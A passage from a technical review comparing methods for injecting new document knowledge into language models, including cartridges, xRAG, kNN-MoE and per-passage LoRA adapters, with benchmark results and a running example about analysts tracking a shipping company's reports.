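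A second token has a = (0, 1), which the context also moves to (1, 1). The same ΔW adds nothing to its result. Putting a 2 in the upper right corner of ΔW fixes this, but the matrix then has rank 2. The new matrix also adds (2, 3) to the result for any token with a = (1, 1), even if the context should make no difference to that token.

In general, a fixed matrix M would have to satisfy Ma = Wδ for every token. That is possible only if Wδ is a linear function of a, and there is no reason to expect this with softmax attention. A rank-16 matrix can also reproduce at most 16 linearly independent changes exactly. Tuesday's announcement should have a large effect on the answer to "Who runs Tarnholm?" and none on the answer about its founding year. Attention can compute the right effect for each question separately, but a fixed adapter has to produce both with the same weights. Dherin and colleagues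 conclude that a single fixed update cannot, in general, represent a context exactly.

An approximation may still be good enough. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, collected the vectors aᵢ and δᵢ for many example tokens and computed the one matrix that fits them all best by least squares,

M = (Σᵢ Wδᵢaᵢᵀ)(Σᵢ aᵢaᵢᵀ)⁻¹.

On the same small Gemma model, the fixed patch did as well as the written instruction in the prompt at adding or multiplying numbers, with 100% accuracy after 10 examples. At naming a country's capital, the patch was 48% accurate, compared with 79% for the instruction.

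They also tested new facts, using invented dictionaries of paired entries. With the dictionary in the prompt, the model always gave the right entry. With the patch, it was right every time for up to 4 entries, 98% of the time for 16 and 91% for 32. Accuracy fell much further when the question's wording differed from the wording used to compute the patch, which is a failure of generality as the earlier table defines it.

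Thirty-two entries are very few for a feed of company reports. But this limit applies to one least-squares method on one small model, and training can do better, as Figuerola Hurtado's adapter did on 15 documents. An adapter only has to lead to the right answers, not copy the text's effect on every token, and experiments are needed to find out how often it does.

### xRAG: a passage in one token

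Some systems combine features of text retrieval and modules. *xRAG* finds a passage as ordinary RAG does but leaves its text out of the prompt. Instead, a small trained network, the projector, converts the passage's embedding, which also serves as the search key, into a single input vector that takes the place of one token in the prompt.

xRAG trains only the projector, which is less than half a percent of the language model's size. The projector first learns to produce vectors from which the model can paraphrase the passage. It is then trained on about a million question-answering and summarization examples, partly by having the model imitate the answers it gives when it has the full text.

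The tests of xRAG used 37 million Wikipedia passages of about 180 tokens each and gave the model only the top result. Averaged over six sets of questions, Mistral 7B scored 36.5 without retrieval, 43.6 with the full passage and 42.5 with xRAG. A single keyword from the passage gave only 37.5, so xRAG's vector carries more than the topic. xRAG's results were weaker where the model had to reason over the passage. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts, it scored 34.1, compared with 38.8 for the full passage.

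xRAG is as easy to update as RAG, since a new report needs only an embedding and no training of its own. But a person can't read the vector or check whether it contains the figure of 410 million euros. The tests say little about this kind of detail, because they use well-known facts from Wikipedia. Mistral already answered 57% of the TriviaQA questions without any passage, and for those the vector may only need to point the model towards something it knows.

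### kNN-MoE: retrieval of routing decisions

kNN-MoE, by Lyu and colleagues, searches a store in the same way but retrieves router scores rather than facts. It starts from an ordinary mixture-of-experts model and a set of questions with known answers. For each token in these examples, it adjusts the router's scores in every layer with one step of gradient descent to make the correct next token more probable. It then stores the router's input as the key and the adjusted scores as the content.

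When the model answers a new question, each layer searches its own store for the nearest key to the current token. If r is the router's own score vector and r_mem the one from the store, the layer uses

r_final = (1 − λ)r + λr_mem,

where λ measures how similar the new input is to the stored key. A close match gives the stored scores most of the weight, and a poor match leaves the router almost unchanged. Using one neighbour worked better than averaging several.

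Across six benchmarks, kNN-MoE raised the overall accuracy of three models by 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points. LoRA fine-tuning on the same examples did about as well on two of the models and gained 3.5 points on the third. For the smallest model, OLMoE, the gains came mostly on questions whose text the model predicted poorly, where accuracy rose by about 6 points on two sets of medical questions.

This kind of memory can help a model use information already stored in its experts, but it cannot supply Monday's revenue figure if no expert contains it. Storing 1,000 examples raised OLMoE's memory use from 16 to 29 GB, or to 17.5 GB with a compressed index, although the same examples would take up at most a few megabytes as text. The examples also need correct answers and must resemble the questions users will ask.

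## Prefixes trained for each document

Researchers first trained prefixes, which they called prompts, for separate tasks rather than documents, and they soon had to work out how to choose among the prefixes.

### From prompt pools to edited facts

*Learning to Prompt for Continual Learning* (2021) introduced the first method to use trained prompts for continual learning, according to *Key-Value Pair-Free Continual Learner via Task-Specific Prompt-Prototype* (2026). The method keeps a pool of prompts for an image model. Each prompt is a short block of trained vectors with its own key. A frozen network turns a new image into a query, and the system uses the prompts whose keys are closest in direction to the query. An optional penalty discourages later tasks from using prompts that earlier tasks used often.

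Training pulls each chosen key towards the queries that matched it, so the keys settle in the middle of clusters of similar images. Errors on the task never change the keys. *Learning to Prompt* reports that keeping the keys separate from the task error is critical to its results, whereas *CODA-Prompt* (2022) treats this as a weakness and trains the keys on the task as well. With either method, similar inputs can match the wrong key. In the 2026 paper's example, a Persian cat matches the key for tabby cats. A question about one shipping company could match another's key in the same way.

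*Progressive Prompts* (Razdaibiedina, Mao and colleagues, 2023) keeps the model frozen, trains a prompt for each new language task and joins it to all the earlier ones. On Google's T5 model, average test accuracy was more than 20% above that of the best earlier method. The method resists forgetting without replaying data from earlier tasks, but the joined prompt grows with every task, so it would soon become unwieldy for a daily feed.

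RECIPE, which Qizhou Chen and colleagues published in 2024, comes closer to what the analysts need. It retrieves a separate trained prompt for each edited fact. Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cartridges++* that a gate determines whether to use a prompt, and that a penalty in training keeps the model's predictions on unrelated questions close to what they would be without one. With this method, the analysts could replace the prompt for Tarnholm's chief executive on Tuesday and delete the one for its revenue on Friday, but they would first have to break every report into single facts.

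### Training a cartridge

A cartridge holds a whole document or collection. Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), who introduced the method in *Cartridges*, first tried training one to predict a document's own text. It memorized a long financial filing almost perfectly, in 107 times less memory than the normal KV cache, but the model then did badly on questions that asked for anything except recitation. Their solution, self-study, has the model ask itself questions about the document:

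1. The developer chooses the cartridge's length, p entries, and fills it with the keys and values of the document's first p tokens.
2. A program puts a chunk of the document, between 512 and 4,096 tokens long, into the model's prompt. It asks the model to start a conversation about the chunk, using one of five kinds of general instruction, such as to ask a question or request a summary.
3. The same model, again with the chunk in its prompt, writes a reply.
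4. The model reads the conversation with the chunk in its prompt and computes the probabilities of each next token. In this role it is the teacher.
5. The model reads the conversation again with only the cartridge in front of it. In this role it is the student. Training adjusts the cartridge's keys and values to bring the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's, while the model's weights stay frozen.

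Write c for the chunk, Z for the cartridge and x₁, x₂, … for the tokens of the conversation. Training minimizes

L(Z) = Σᵢ D( p(· | c, x₁…xᵢ₋₁) ‖ p(· | Z, x₁…xᵢ₋₁) ),

summed over all conversations. D is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ_w P(w) ln(P(w)/Q(w)),

where w runs over all possible next tokens. It is zero when P and Q are the same.

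Suppose the next token in an answer about Tarnholm's revenue is "410". The teacher, which has the report in its context, gives it a probability of 0.9, and the student gives it 0.3. With all other tokens counted as one, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.7), or about 0.79. If training raises the student's probability to 0.8, the divergence falls to about 0.04. The student is also trained to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to wrong tokens.

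Training cartridges to match the teacher scored 33.5 on a test of translation from Kalamang, a language with almost no presence on the web, compared with 24.9 for ordinary next-token prediction on the same conversations. The score measures overlap in short runs of characters with a correct translation. The starting values mattered even more. On questions about patient records, cartridges that started from the document's opening tokens reached 55% accuracy, compared with 30% for those that started from random numbers.

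### Memory, speed and unrelated questions

On average across their benchmarks, Eyuboglu and colleagues' cartridges matched the quality of putting the full text in the prompt, with 38.6 times less memory. At its peak, a server could produce 26.4 times as many tokens per second, because smaller caches let one GPU serve more users at once. Training one cartridge took about half an hour on eight H100 GPUs.

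The saving was up to 100-fold for questions about research papers but only about 10-fold for LongHealth, a set of multiple-choice questions on long, fictional patient records. In a blog post about the work, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and Arora report that a 0.96 GB cartridge scored 55.1% on LongHealth, slightly above the full text, and that a 52 MB one scored 47.7%. DuoAttention, which compresses the ordinary cache, scored 43.0% with 6.77 GB. A cartridge can also cover a text that is too long for the model to read at once. With a cartridge trained on a 484,000-token Kalamang textbook, a Llama model with a 128,000-token limit translated better than it did when given the first 130,000 tokens of the book.

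Eyuboglu and colleagues also compared cartridges with LoRA adapters trained in the same way. As the adapters grew from 0.15 to 1.06 GB, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 54.7% to 45.3%. With cartridges of similar sizes, it fell only from 54.7% to 54.3%. This suggested that a cartridge barely reduces accuracy on questions unrelated to its document.

Laguna and colleagues tested this more thoroughly, with 1,500 general-knowledge questions and 541 instructions whose results a program can check, and found a good deal of harm. Cartridges disturbed the model's answers more than the full, irrelevant document did, and the model sometimes attributed its answer to the document. It also often answered questions about the document as if missing evidence were there, which is the wrong behaviour after Friday's withdrawal.

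Two simple changes removed most of the damage to unrelated answers. One was to draw 5% of the training material from general conversations, using the model without a cartridge as the teacher. The other was to add a router that compares each question with the ten most similar self-study questions and uses the cartridge only if they are similar enough. The router accepted more than 90% of questions about the document and rejected more than 90% of the others. However, Laguna and colleagues set its threshold using general requests. A router for Tarnholm's cartridge would also have to reject questions about other shipping companies.

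### Keys as routers

Diaz (2025), in *Learned Structure in Cartridges*, tracked a cartridge's keys and values during training and found that the values often rotated ten times as far as the keys. Diaz concludes that the keys act as stable routers inside the cartridge and that the values hold most of the document's content.

To test this, Diaz took a cartridge for patient records and replaced its keys with those of a cartridge for different material. Llama 3.1 8B then answered 68 of 200 questions correctly, down from 76, and Qwen3-4B answered 57, down from 71. Both cartridges in each pair started from the same Wikipedia article, so their keys would be similar if training barely moved them.

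The Llama result is weaker evidence that keys are interchangeable than it first appears. Only 34 of its 68 correct answers were to questions that the original cartridge also answered correctly, and about 26 would be expected by chance. The swap therefore changed many answers even though the total stayed nearly the same. The Qwen result is better evidence because the overlap was 40 of 57, about twice the number expected by chance.

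If keys are interchangeable, they may distinguish poorly between documents. Suppose a system loads 20 cartridges with identical keys. Every query matches all of them equally well, so the right cartridge gets only a twentieth of the attention that goes to cartridges. Real cartridges are not this alike, especially if each starts from its own document, but training a cartridge alone does not push its keys to differ from those of other cartridges.

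### Why cartridges trained apart fail together

Eyuboglu and colleagues reported that separately trained cartridges work together without further training. They tested pairs of cartridges trained on annual reports from AMD, Pepsi, American Express and Boeing, with questions that required information from two reports. A pair did better than either cartridge alone and better than the text of the reports truncated to fit the model's limit. But both alternatives lacked much of the necessary information, so the result does not show that cartridges can be combined without loss.

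Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026), at Amazon, tried many more in *Cartridges at Scale*. They used Qwen3-8B and all 20 LongHealth patients, with a cartridge of about 585 entries for each patient. Separately trained cartridges scored 73.6% with oracle routing, which supplied only the right patient's cartridge. With all 20 loaded, they scored 26.0%, lower than the 37.5% the model scored with no records at all. Guessing would give 20%.

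*What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (Shepard, 2026) reports results between these extremes. With Llama 3.1 8B and larger cartridges, accuracy was 60% when the model had only the right cartridge. It was about 4 points lower with two cartridges loaded, which could be chance, 17 points lower with four and 26 points lower with eight. Removing the extra start-of-text markers, which are much like the repeated first tokens in joined caches, cut the loss with eight cartridges by about half, to 12.5 points. Each question concerned a single patient, so the remaining loss probably comes from interference rather than from missing links between documents.

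### Training with distractors

Hardalov and colleagues' remedy is to train the cartridges together. For each self-study conversation, the student sees

- only the right cartridge Z\*, with probability 0.75
- Z\* and k other cartridges picked at random, with probability 0.25

where k is a random number from 1 up to a chosen maximum, usually 10. The teacher still sees only text from the right document. To match it, the student has to find the right cartridge and ignore the distractors. Training adjusts every cartridge that the student sees, so a cartridge also learns how to behave when the question concerns another document.

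The 20 LongHealth cartridges fit on one GPU, but hundreds do not. Training 500,000 entries at once would take more than 270 GB of GPU memory. A program therefore keeps 20 cartridges on the GPU and the rest in ordinary memory or on disk. Every ten training steps, it replaces half of the 20 with the cartridges that have had the least training so far. A newly loaded cartridge gets small adjustments for its first 20 steps, because large ones could make training unstable.

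Training with up to 20 cartridges active raised accuracy with all 20 loaded from 26.0% to 77.8%, almost the same as with only the right one loaded (79.0%). The order of the cartridges made no difference. When the right cartridge was missing from the set, accuracy fell to between 27% and 31%, which confirms that the model was using that cartridge in particular. When training used at most ten cartridges at a time, accuracy with all 20 loaded was only 56.4%, because the training did not prepare the cartridges to work with many more distractors than it had included.

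A single cartridge for the whole collection would avoid these difficulties, but it scored lower. On LongHealth, a single cartridge with 20,000 entries scored 70.5%, while the 20 jointly trained cartridges scored 77.8% with about 12,000 entries in total and no help in finding the right patient. The gap was wider on FinQA, a set of calculations from 380 company earnings reports, where a single cartridge never scored above 14.1% and separate ones of about the same total size scored 45.0%. Oracle routing helped the separate cartridges there, but the 31-point gap is probably too large for routing alone to explain.

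### Which documents compress well

The table gives Hardalov and colleagues' main results. Its "right cartridge" columns use oracle routing, and its last two columns use a search. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except for QASPER, where they measure word overlap with the right answer.

| Collection | Average length (tokens) | Right document as text | Right cartridge, 2× shorter | Right cartridge, 100× shorter | Text RAG | Cartridges with search |
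|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongHealth (patient records) | 11,700 | 87.4 | 81.1 | 77.3 | 75.4 | 76.5 |
| QuALITY (stories and articles) | 5,713 | 82.5 | 78.6 | 76.4 | 73.9 | 75.3 |
| QASPER (research papers) | 4,751 | 56.7 | 54.9 (3× shorter) | 53.1 | No test | No test |
| TechQA (IBM support notes) | 1,509 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 74.7 | 73.2 | 71.0 |
| FinQA (earnings reports) | 1,026 | 66.8 | 62.7 | 23.0 | Ahead of cartridges | 52.8 |

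Compression did not reduce performance on the support notes at any length, although the shortest documents did not quite reach 100-fold compression because cartridges had a minimum of 16 entries. Performance also held up well on the stories and research papers, but Qwen's original training data probably included some of them, so the cartridge may have had to supply less information. Tarnholm's reports would not have this advantage because they are new.

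They would be most like the earnings reports, whose scores fell fastest, partly because the self-study conversations covered prose more than tables. For a Lockheed Martin report, 87% of the conversations in one sample mentioned a $264 million fall in operating profit, which was described in the prose. Only 3 to 5% gave the annual sales figures from the table, and the model failed all four test questions that needed them. Accuracy on ten of the reports rose from 55.9% to 64.7%, close to the 66.8% for text, when a larger model wrote the questions 20 at a time and longer documents got more questions.

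Frequent practice on a figure did not always lead the model to recall it correctly. In a report from the delivery company UPS, the model confused the returns of two stock indexes, although both figures appeared in 69% of the conversations. A question about another report required a goodwill figure of 6,900, and the model made up a different number in each of three runs. Each time, it detected that its total did not add up but still gave an answer. For a question about Tarnholm's revenue, a made-up figure would be worse than a reply of "I don't know".

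### Cartridges found by search

Hardalov and colleagues choose cartridges with an ordinary text search. The index holds the documents in chunks of up to 1,024 tokens, and the search retrieves up to ten chunks for each question. The system then loads the cartridges for the documents those chunks came from, in place of the text. It therefore depends on the same search as RAG and needs the original text for the index.

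On LongHealth, the best text RAG result was 75.4% with 9,860 tokens of retrieved text, while cartridges reached 76.5% with 566 entries. On QuALITY, cartridges scored 75.3% with 2,635 entries, compared with 73.9% for 4,754 tokens of text. Text scored higher on TechQA, 73.2% to 71.0%, possibly because the answers depend on exact wording, and Hardalov and colleagues acknowledge that it also does better on FinQA. Their summary that cartridges match or exceed RAG is therefore true of two of the four collections they compared. They left out QASPER because its questions, such as "What datasets do they use?", do not identify the paper.

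Document length may explain much of this pattern. A patient record is more than eleven times as long as the largest chunk, so text RAG supplies only fragments of it, while the cartridge covers the whole record. An earnings report is about as long as one chunk, so RAG already supplies nearly all of it, and the cartridge loses some information without adding much coverage. Retrieving whole patient records into the prompt might have been more accurate than using cartridges, though it would have used much more memory, but the comparison did not test this.

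On FinQA, the best setting with search loaded the cartridges for five chunks and scored 52.8%, about 10 points below loading the right cartridge alone. The search missed the right report for about 8% of questions, which could explain at most 8 of those points. Loading the cartridges for ten chunks included the right report more often but lowered accuracy to 50.7%. Similar reports therefore still seem to interfere with each other somewhat after joint training. This matters for the analysts, whose 200 companies file similar tables every quarter.

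### A document that arrives tomorrow

Separate cartridges should be easy to update, and Hardalov and colleagues criticize the single cartridge because adding any document means retraining it. But they trained each collection as a whole and added no documents afterwards. If Tarnholm's announcement arrives on Tuesday, the existing cartridges will have been trained without its cartridge as a distractor.

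The analysts could train Tuesday's cartridge separately and, for each question, load only the cartridge for the top search result. A separately trained cartridge worked fairly well by itself on LongHealth. However, the search ranked the right document first for only about 70% of FinQA questions and 77% of LongHealth questions, so loading only one cartridge would lose many correct answers.

The analysts could also train the new cartridge with the old ones present but frozen. Conversations about Tuesday's announcement could teach it to influence answers when the others are present. To learn when not to influence them, it would also need conversations about the older reports, so the analysts would have to keep those. The old cartridges would not adapt to the new one. Neither Hardalov and colleagues nor Shepard tested this, and the poor result with 20 cartridges after training with ten is a reason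 for caution. Shepard mixed conversations about other patients into each cartridge's training, which gave no protection, but the other cartridges were not present during that training.

Shepard's other experiment comes closest to testing updates with documents that arrive later. It kept a single cartridge of 2,048 entries and added 13 patient records one at a time by continuing its training. Without replay of the earlier conversations, the final cartridge answered 37.5% of questions about all the records correctly, which is within chance variation of the 35.0% scored by a cartridge that was never updated. Replaying half of the earlier material raised this to 51.8%, and replaying all of it raised it to 52.5%. A new cartridge trained on everything at once scored 46.4%. So new documents can be added to a cartridge, but only if the training also replays material from the old ones. Unlike the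 two Tarnholm reports, these records never contradicted each other.

Evidence on changed facts is less encouraging. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) trained cartridges for Qwen3-8B on successive monthly copies of Wikipedia articles, about 528 articles at a time. The cartridges left knowledge of unchanged facts mostly intact, but scores on changed facts averaged 0.8 points below the original model's. One cartridge per article might do better, because each cartridge here had to cover hundreds of articles, an arrangement that did badly in Hardalov and colleagues' tests.

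Instead of retraining, the analysts could leave Monday's cartridge alone and put Tuesday's correction beside it. Shepard tested corrections with ordinary text and saved KV caches, using questions that combine two facts. The model answered all of these questions correctly from a corrected text and incorrectly from the outdated one. A single correction, worded like the original text, produced the right answer only about a third of the time. With 511 other updates in the prompt, this fell to 9%, or to 23.5% when a search picked out the most relevant updates. With text RAG, the analysts can avoid this problem by deleting the old report from the index.

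The model used the correction much more often, 93% of the time, when the wording repeated the question it answered. Shepard found the same effect with trained cartridges. The analysts could therefore write Tuesday's update as an answer to "Who is Tarnholm's chief executive?", if they can predict what users will ask. The model used false answers in this form almost as readily as true ones, so anyone able to add updates could control its answers.

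## Adapters trained for each document and found by search

A system can find LoRA adapters the same way as cartridges, by searching the text they came from. In *Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Su, Yan and colleagues (2025) built a system with one adapter for every passage in a collection.

### How Parametric RAG works

Su and colleagues used short Wikipedia passages. They prepared each passage in advance:

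1. The language model rewrites the passage in different words.
2. The model writes three questions about the passage, with answers.
3. A program joins the rewritten passage to each question and answer. Training on this text, one token after another, adjusts a new rank-2 adapter in the feed-forward layers.

When a user asks a question, three more steps follow:

4. BM25 finds the three passages that match the question best.
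5. The system adds their adapters to the model's weights, so that each adapted matrix becomes W + α(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₃A₃), where α is a fixed scaling factor.
6. The model answers with only the question in its prompt.

Scores were lowest when training used the passage alone. Leaving out the questions lowered scores more than leaving out the rewrite. Cartridges also needed practice questions.

Su and colleagues calculate that an adapter for Llama-3-8B takes up 4.72 MB. Their formula covers two feed-forward matrices per layer, but Llama has three, and adapting all of them would take 7.1 MB. Even at 4.72 MB each, adapters for the 37 million passages that xRAG searched would fill about 175 TB. Su and colleagues suggest making adapters only for the small share of passages needed for most questions.

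They also estimate that preparing a passage takes as much computation as processing its text 12 times. If each question then saves the model from reading three passages, the adapters start to save computation overall after about four questions per passage. Many passages in a daily feed of company reports would never get that many questions.

### Scores with and without the text

The table shows F1 scores, which measure how well the words of a response match those of the reference answer.

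| Questions | Llama-3-8B: text | Adapters | Both | Llama-3.2-1B: text | Adapters | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 33.7 | 39.3 | 42.6 | 25.2 | 27.6 | 32.4 |
| HotpotQA | 22.8 | 35.6 | 45.6 | 26.7 | 20.0 | 26.9 |
| PopQA | 16.1 | 24.1 | 30.6 | 18.4 | 22.1 | 29.6 |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 35.5 | 45.4 | 47.3 | 37.3 | 34.8 | 41.0 |

Adapters alone did better than text RAG on all four sets with the larger model and on two with the smaller one. Combining adapters with text did best in every case. Adapters alone were also somewhat faster than text RAG. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the larger model took 2.34 seconds per question, plus 0.32 seconds to merge and load the adapters, compared with 3.03 seconds for text RAG.

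In another experiment, Su and colleagues trained the adapters on 600 questions and answers from the benchmarks' training sets, none of which appeared in the tests, before training them on passages. This warm-up raised the larger model's score from 35.6 to 45.0 on HotpotQA and from 45.4 to 55.9 on ComplexWebQuestions. Most of that gain probably comes from learning what kind of answer the tests expect. The gain is about as large as the adapters' lead over text RAG, so that lead may not come from stored facts.

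### What the adapters store

*Dynamic and Parametric Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), a tutorial on these methods, presents adapters as a more effective way to give a model outside information. Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that scoring answers with F1 had made adapters look better than they were. In one example, a news story reports that the singer Tamar Braxton fractured her nose. With the text in its prompt, a model correctly answered "her nose, as she fractured it and lost some teeth", which scored 0.33 because of the extra words. With the adapter, it answered "her nose" and scored 1.

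They repeated the comparison without worked examples in the prompts, and had a larger model judge whether each response contained the right answer. Averaged over the four sets, adapters alone now scored lower than text RAG with Llama-3.2-1B (25.6% against 28.0%) and Qwen2.5-1.5B (20.2% against 24.1%), and slightly higher with Qwen2.5-7B (33.3% against 31.3%).

Models have already learned some of the Wikipedia facts in those sets in training. To test systems on new facts, Tang and colleagues collected 300 news articles from 2025, published after the models' training data ended, and had a language model write 600 questions about them. Every system received the right passages, so search errors did not affect the results. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

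| Model | No source | Adapters only | Text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.5 | 13.5 | 64.2 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 64.0 | 70.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.8 | 20.3 | 69.8 | 77.2 |

The adapters gave less than a tenth of the improvement that the text gave. This is the most relevant result on Parametric RAG for a feed of new company reports. An adapter made this way from Monday's report would usually fail to supply Tarnholm's revenue. The cause seems to be the adapters' brief training and small size, since Figuerola Hurtado's much larger ones answered most questions correctly closed-book.

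Tang and colleagues also tested passages with deliberately false facts, which is similar to replacing Aalders with Falk. Adapters made the models give the passage's version more often, but text did so more reliably, and using both worked best. When all three passages were random, adapters alone never scored below the original model. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model can ignore irrelevant adapters. A simpler explanation is that the adapters contain too few facts to mislead the model much.

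It is less obvious why adapters help when the text is already in the prompt. They might carry facts from the passage, or they might just make the model better at reading passages and answering briefly. To test this, Tang and colleagues trained one general adapter on 400 examples from many passages and used it with the text. The passage's own adapters did better in five of six comparisons, by 0.3 to 9.7 points, but the general adapter did better in the sixth, by 7.3 points. Tang and colleagues attribute the benefit mainly to knowledge of the document, but these results are too mixed to establish that.

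*Mostly Reading* (2026) used a closer control, drawn from the same population as the document adapters. The choice of adapter mattered when the model had to fill in missing words without the document, but hardly mattered when the document was in the prompt. This suggests that most of the extra benefit comes from better reading. *A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory* (2026) also found facts in adapters, which were trained on small sets of linked facts about an entity. The model could recall these facts closed-book, but the system could not retrieve them from the question alone.

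*Dynamic Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation for Test-time Knowledge Enhancement* (2025) introduces DyPRAG, which uses a hypernetwork to produce a passage's adapter when it is needed, so that adapters don't have to be stored for every passage. On the 2025 news, Tang and colleagues found no significant difference between using DyPRAG's adapters and using none. The hypernetwork produced nearly the same adapter for every passage, so it had probably learned a style of answering.

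### Choosing an adapter for every token

*LoRA-Augmented Generation (LAG) for Knowledge-Intensive Language Tasks* (Fleshman and Van Durme, 2025) chooses adapters without searching any text, which is useful if the original documents are confidential or no longer available. For a Llama model with 3 billion weights, Fleshman and Van Durme trained a rank-8 adapter on each of 1,000 Wikipedia articles, and one adapter for each of five tasks, such as fact checking and question answering.

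LAG chooses separately for each token in each layer. It first uses a standard factorization, the singular value decomposition, to rewrite an adapter's product BA as USVᵀ. The columns of U and of V are unit vectors at right angles to each other, and S holds the strength of each direction, from highest to lowest. The matrix A\* = SVᵀ then has one row for each direction of input that the adapter responds to. Its first row, a\*, is the direction with the strongest response. For a token's vector x, LAG

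1. computes |a\*·x| for all 1,000 adapters and keeps the 20 with the highest values
2. computes the length ‖A\*x‖ for those 20 and applies the adapter with the highest value.

Suppose the two strongest directions give 3 and 0 for a token in adapter A, and 2.5 and 2.5 in adapter B. The first step ranks A higher. The second step compares √(3² + 0²) = 3 with √(2.5² + 2.5²) ≈ 3.5 and picks B. Running the full comparison on all 1,000 adapters would take about eight times as much computation.

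Multiplying by U does not change a vector's length, so ‖A\*x‖ equals ‖BAx‖, the size of the change that the adapter would make. LAG therefore picks the adapter with the largest effect on the token, which may not be the one with the right facts. For a question about Tarnholm's chief executive, an old adapter trained on a document that names Aalders could have as large an effect as the one trained on a document that names Falk.

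Fleshman and Van Durme report scores as a percentage of the score with oracle routing, where the model always gets the right article and task adapters. The original model averaged 59.5% and LAG 92.1%. Loading only the article adapter that BM25 found, as in Parametric RAG, gave 62.6%, and text RAG without adapters gave 72.0%. Most of LAG's gain therefore seems to come from the task adapters. On question answering, LAG and the original model both scored 86.0%.

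Combining text RAG with LAG's task adapters gave the best average, 95.0%, but the differences between the ways of supplying knowledge were not statistically significant. Supplying knowledge as text worked best on questions that consist of a name and a relation, because BM25 can match the name directly. The analysts would ask many questions of this kind, such as "Tarnholm, chief executive".

### Twenty adapters for the whole collection

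Su, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric Retrieval-Augmented Generation using Latent Routing of LoRA Adapters*, reduce the storage instead. Their method, Poly-PRAG, has 20 adapters for the whole collection and represents each passage as a mixture of them. A table has one row per passage and one column per adapter. If α₁ to α₂₀ are the weights for a passage in some layer, its adapter there is

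(Σᵢ αᵢBᵢ)(Σᵢ αᵢAᵢ).

Training adjusts the table and the adapters together. BM25 still finds the passages, and the system then looks up their rows.

With no text in the prompt, mixing shared adapters with different weights for each passage gave an average F1 score of 42.7 on Llama-3-8B, compared with 41.6 for one adapter per passage. On Llama-3.2-1B the scores were 32.7 and 27.0. For the HotpotQA documents on Llama-3-8B, a version with eight shared adapters took up 218 MB, compared with 24 GB for separate adapters. Giving every adapter the same weight for every passage lowered the smaller model's score to 23.3, close to its 22.8 with no adapters, so nearly all of the gain on that model depended on the passage-specific weights.

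They may not represent facts, however. When Su, Mo and colleagues grouped the rows of the table, three questions about the occupations two people share fell into one group, although the people were different. The study also used only 300 documents per benchmark and scored answers with F1, which rewards a learned answer format.

To add a document later, Poly-PRAG can freeze the 20 adapters and train only a new row. In a test where 3% of the documents were new, the F1 score was 41.4, compared with 42.5 after full training. But the original model scored 39.5 on the same type of question without any documents, so the test could hardly detect missing facts. A new row can only mix what the adapters already hold, and none of them holds Tarnholm's revenue. Sharing adapters also makes Friday's withdrawal harder, because deleting the report's row doesn't remove whatever the adapters learned from it.

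### Separating facts from ways of answering

If document adapters contain much general answering behaviour, adding several together applies that behaviour several times. For example, if each adapter is the sum of a common part T for this behaviour and a part Kᵢ with the document's facts, three adapters add up to 3T + K₁ + K₂ + K₃. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Task Subspaces for Composable Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation*, try to prevent this by training a task adapter first. They then freeze it and keep it switched on while training the document adapters, which therefore have less need to relearn the task.

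A penalty keeps the two kinds of adapter apart. The rows of a LoRA matrix A are the directions of input that the adapter responds to. With A_T for the task adapter and A_K for a document's adapter, training adds

λ‖A_T A_Kᵀ‖²

to the usual loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty and the squared norm is the sum of all squared entries. It is zero when every row of one matrix is at right angles to every row of the other. A stricter version builds A_K only from such directions, so the overlap is always zero.

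Su, Zhang and colleagues tested three Llama models with one to ten passages. Parametric RAG often got worse with more passages, while the new versions were usually steadier. Text RAG remained competitive in some tests, and the researchers call their findings preliminary. Their method also averages the document adapters, whereas the original Parametric RAG adds them up, so some of the steadiness may come from keeping the total change small. The penalty does not separate one document's adapter from another's. If search finds both of Tarnholm's reports, the adapters for Aalders and Falk are still averaged together.

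### Decoupled Mixture-of-Experts

Yue, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Mixture-of-Experts for Parametric Knowledge Injection*, let the choice of adapters change while the model is writing, whereas the other methods choose them once, before the answer begins. Their system, DMoE, stores 27,613 experts, one for each passage of about 100 words. Each expert is a rank-4 LoRA adapter, trained much as in Parametric RAG but placed only in the feed-forward part of the last layer. On Llama-3.2-1B, an expert has 122,880 parameters and takes about 10 seconds to train, and the whole store takes up 13 GB of disk space.

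Before each new token, DMoE computes the entropy of the model's prediction,

H = −Σ_w p(w) ln p(w),

where p(w) is the probability of token w. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. DMoE looks for experts when H exceeds 2.0, the value for an even choice among about seven tokens. BM25 then compares the question and the answer so far with the text behind each expert. The system adds the best three experts to the model's weights and keeps them until the entropy next exceeds the threshold.

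The router is an ordinary text index that needs no training, so updates are simple. On Friday, the analysts would delete Tarnholm's expert and its index entry.

Tuesday's update is harder to handle because the model can be wrong even when its entropy is low. If it confidently answers Aalders, the search for the expert that would answer Falk never runs. Yue and colleagues sorted 300 questions by the original model's entropy. Even in the fifth with the lowest entropy, DMoE gave the exact right answer only 42% of the time, so low entropy is a weak sign that the model will answer correctly.

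### Why the experts are in the last layer

Changing experts in the middle of an answer would normally make the KV cache invalid. Each layer computes a token's key and value from the vector that enters it. An expert in the feed-forward part of layer m changes that layer's output, and so the vectors entering all later layers. After a switch, the cached keys and values from layer m+1 upwards no longer match the running model. The system must either recompute them for all the text so far or continue with outdated ones.

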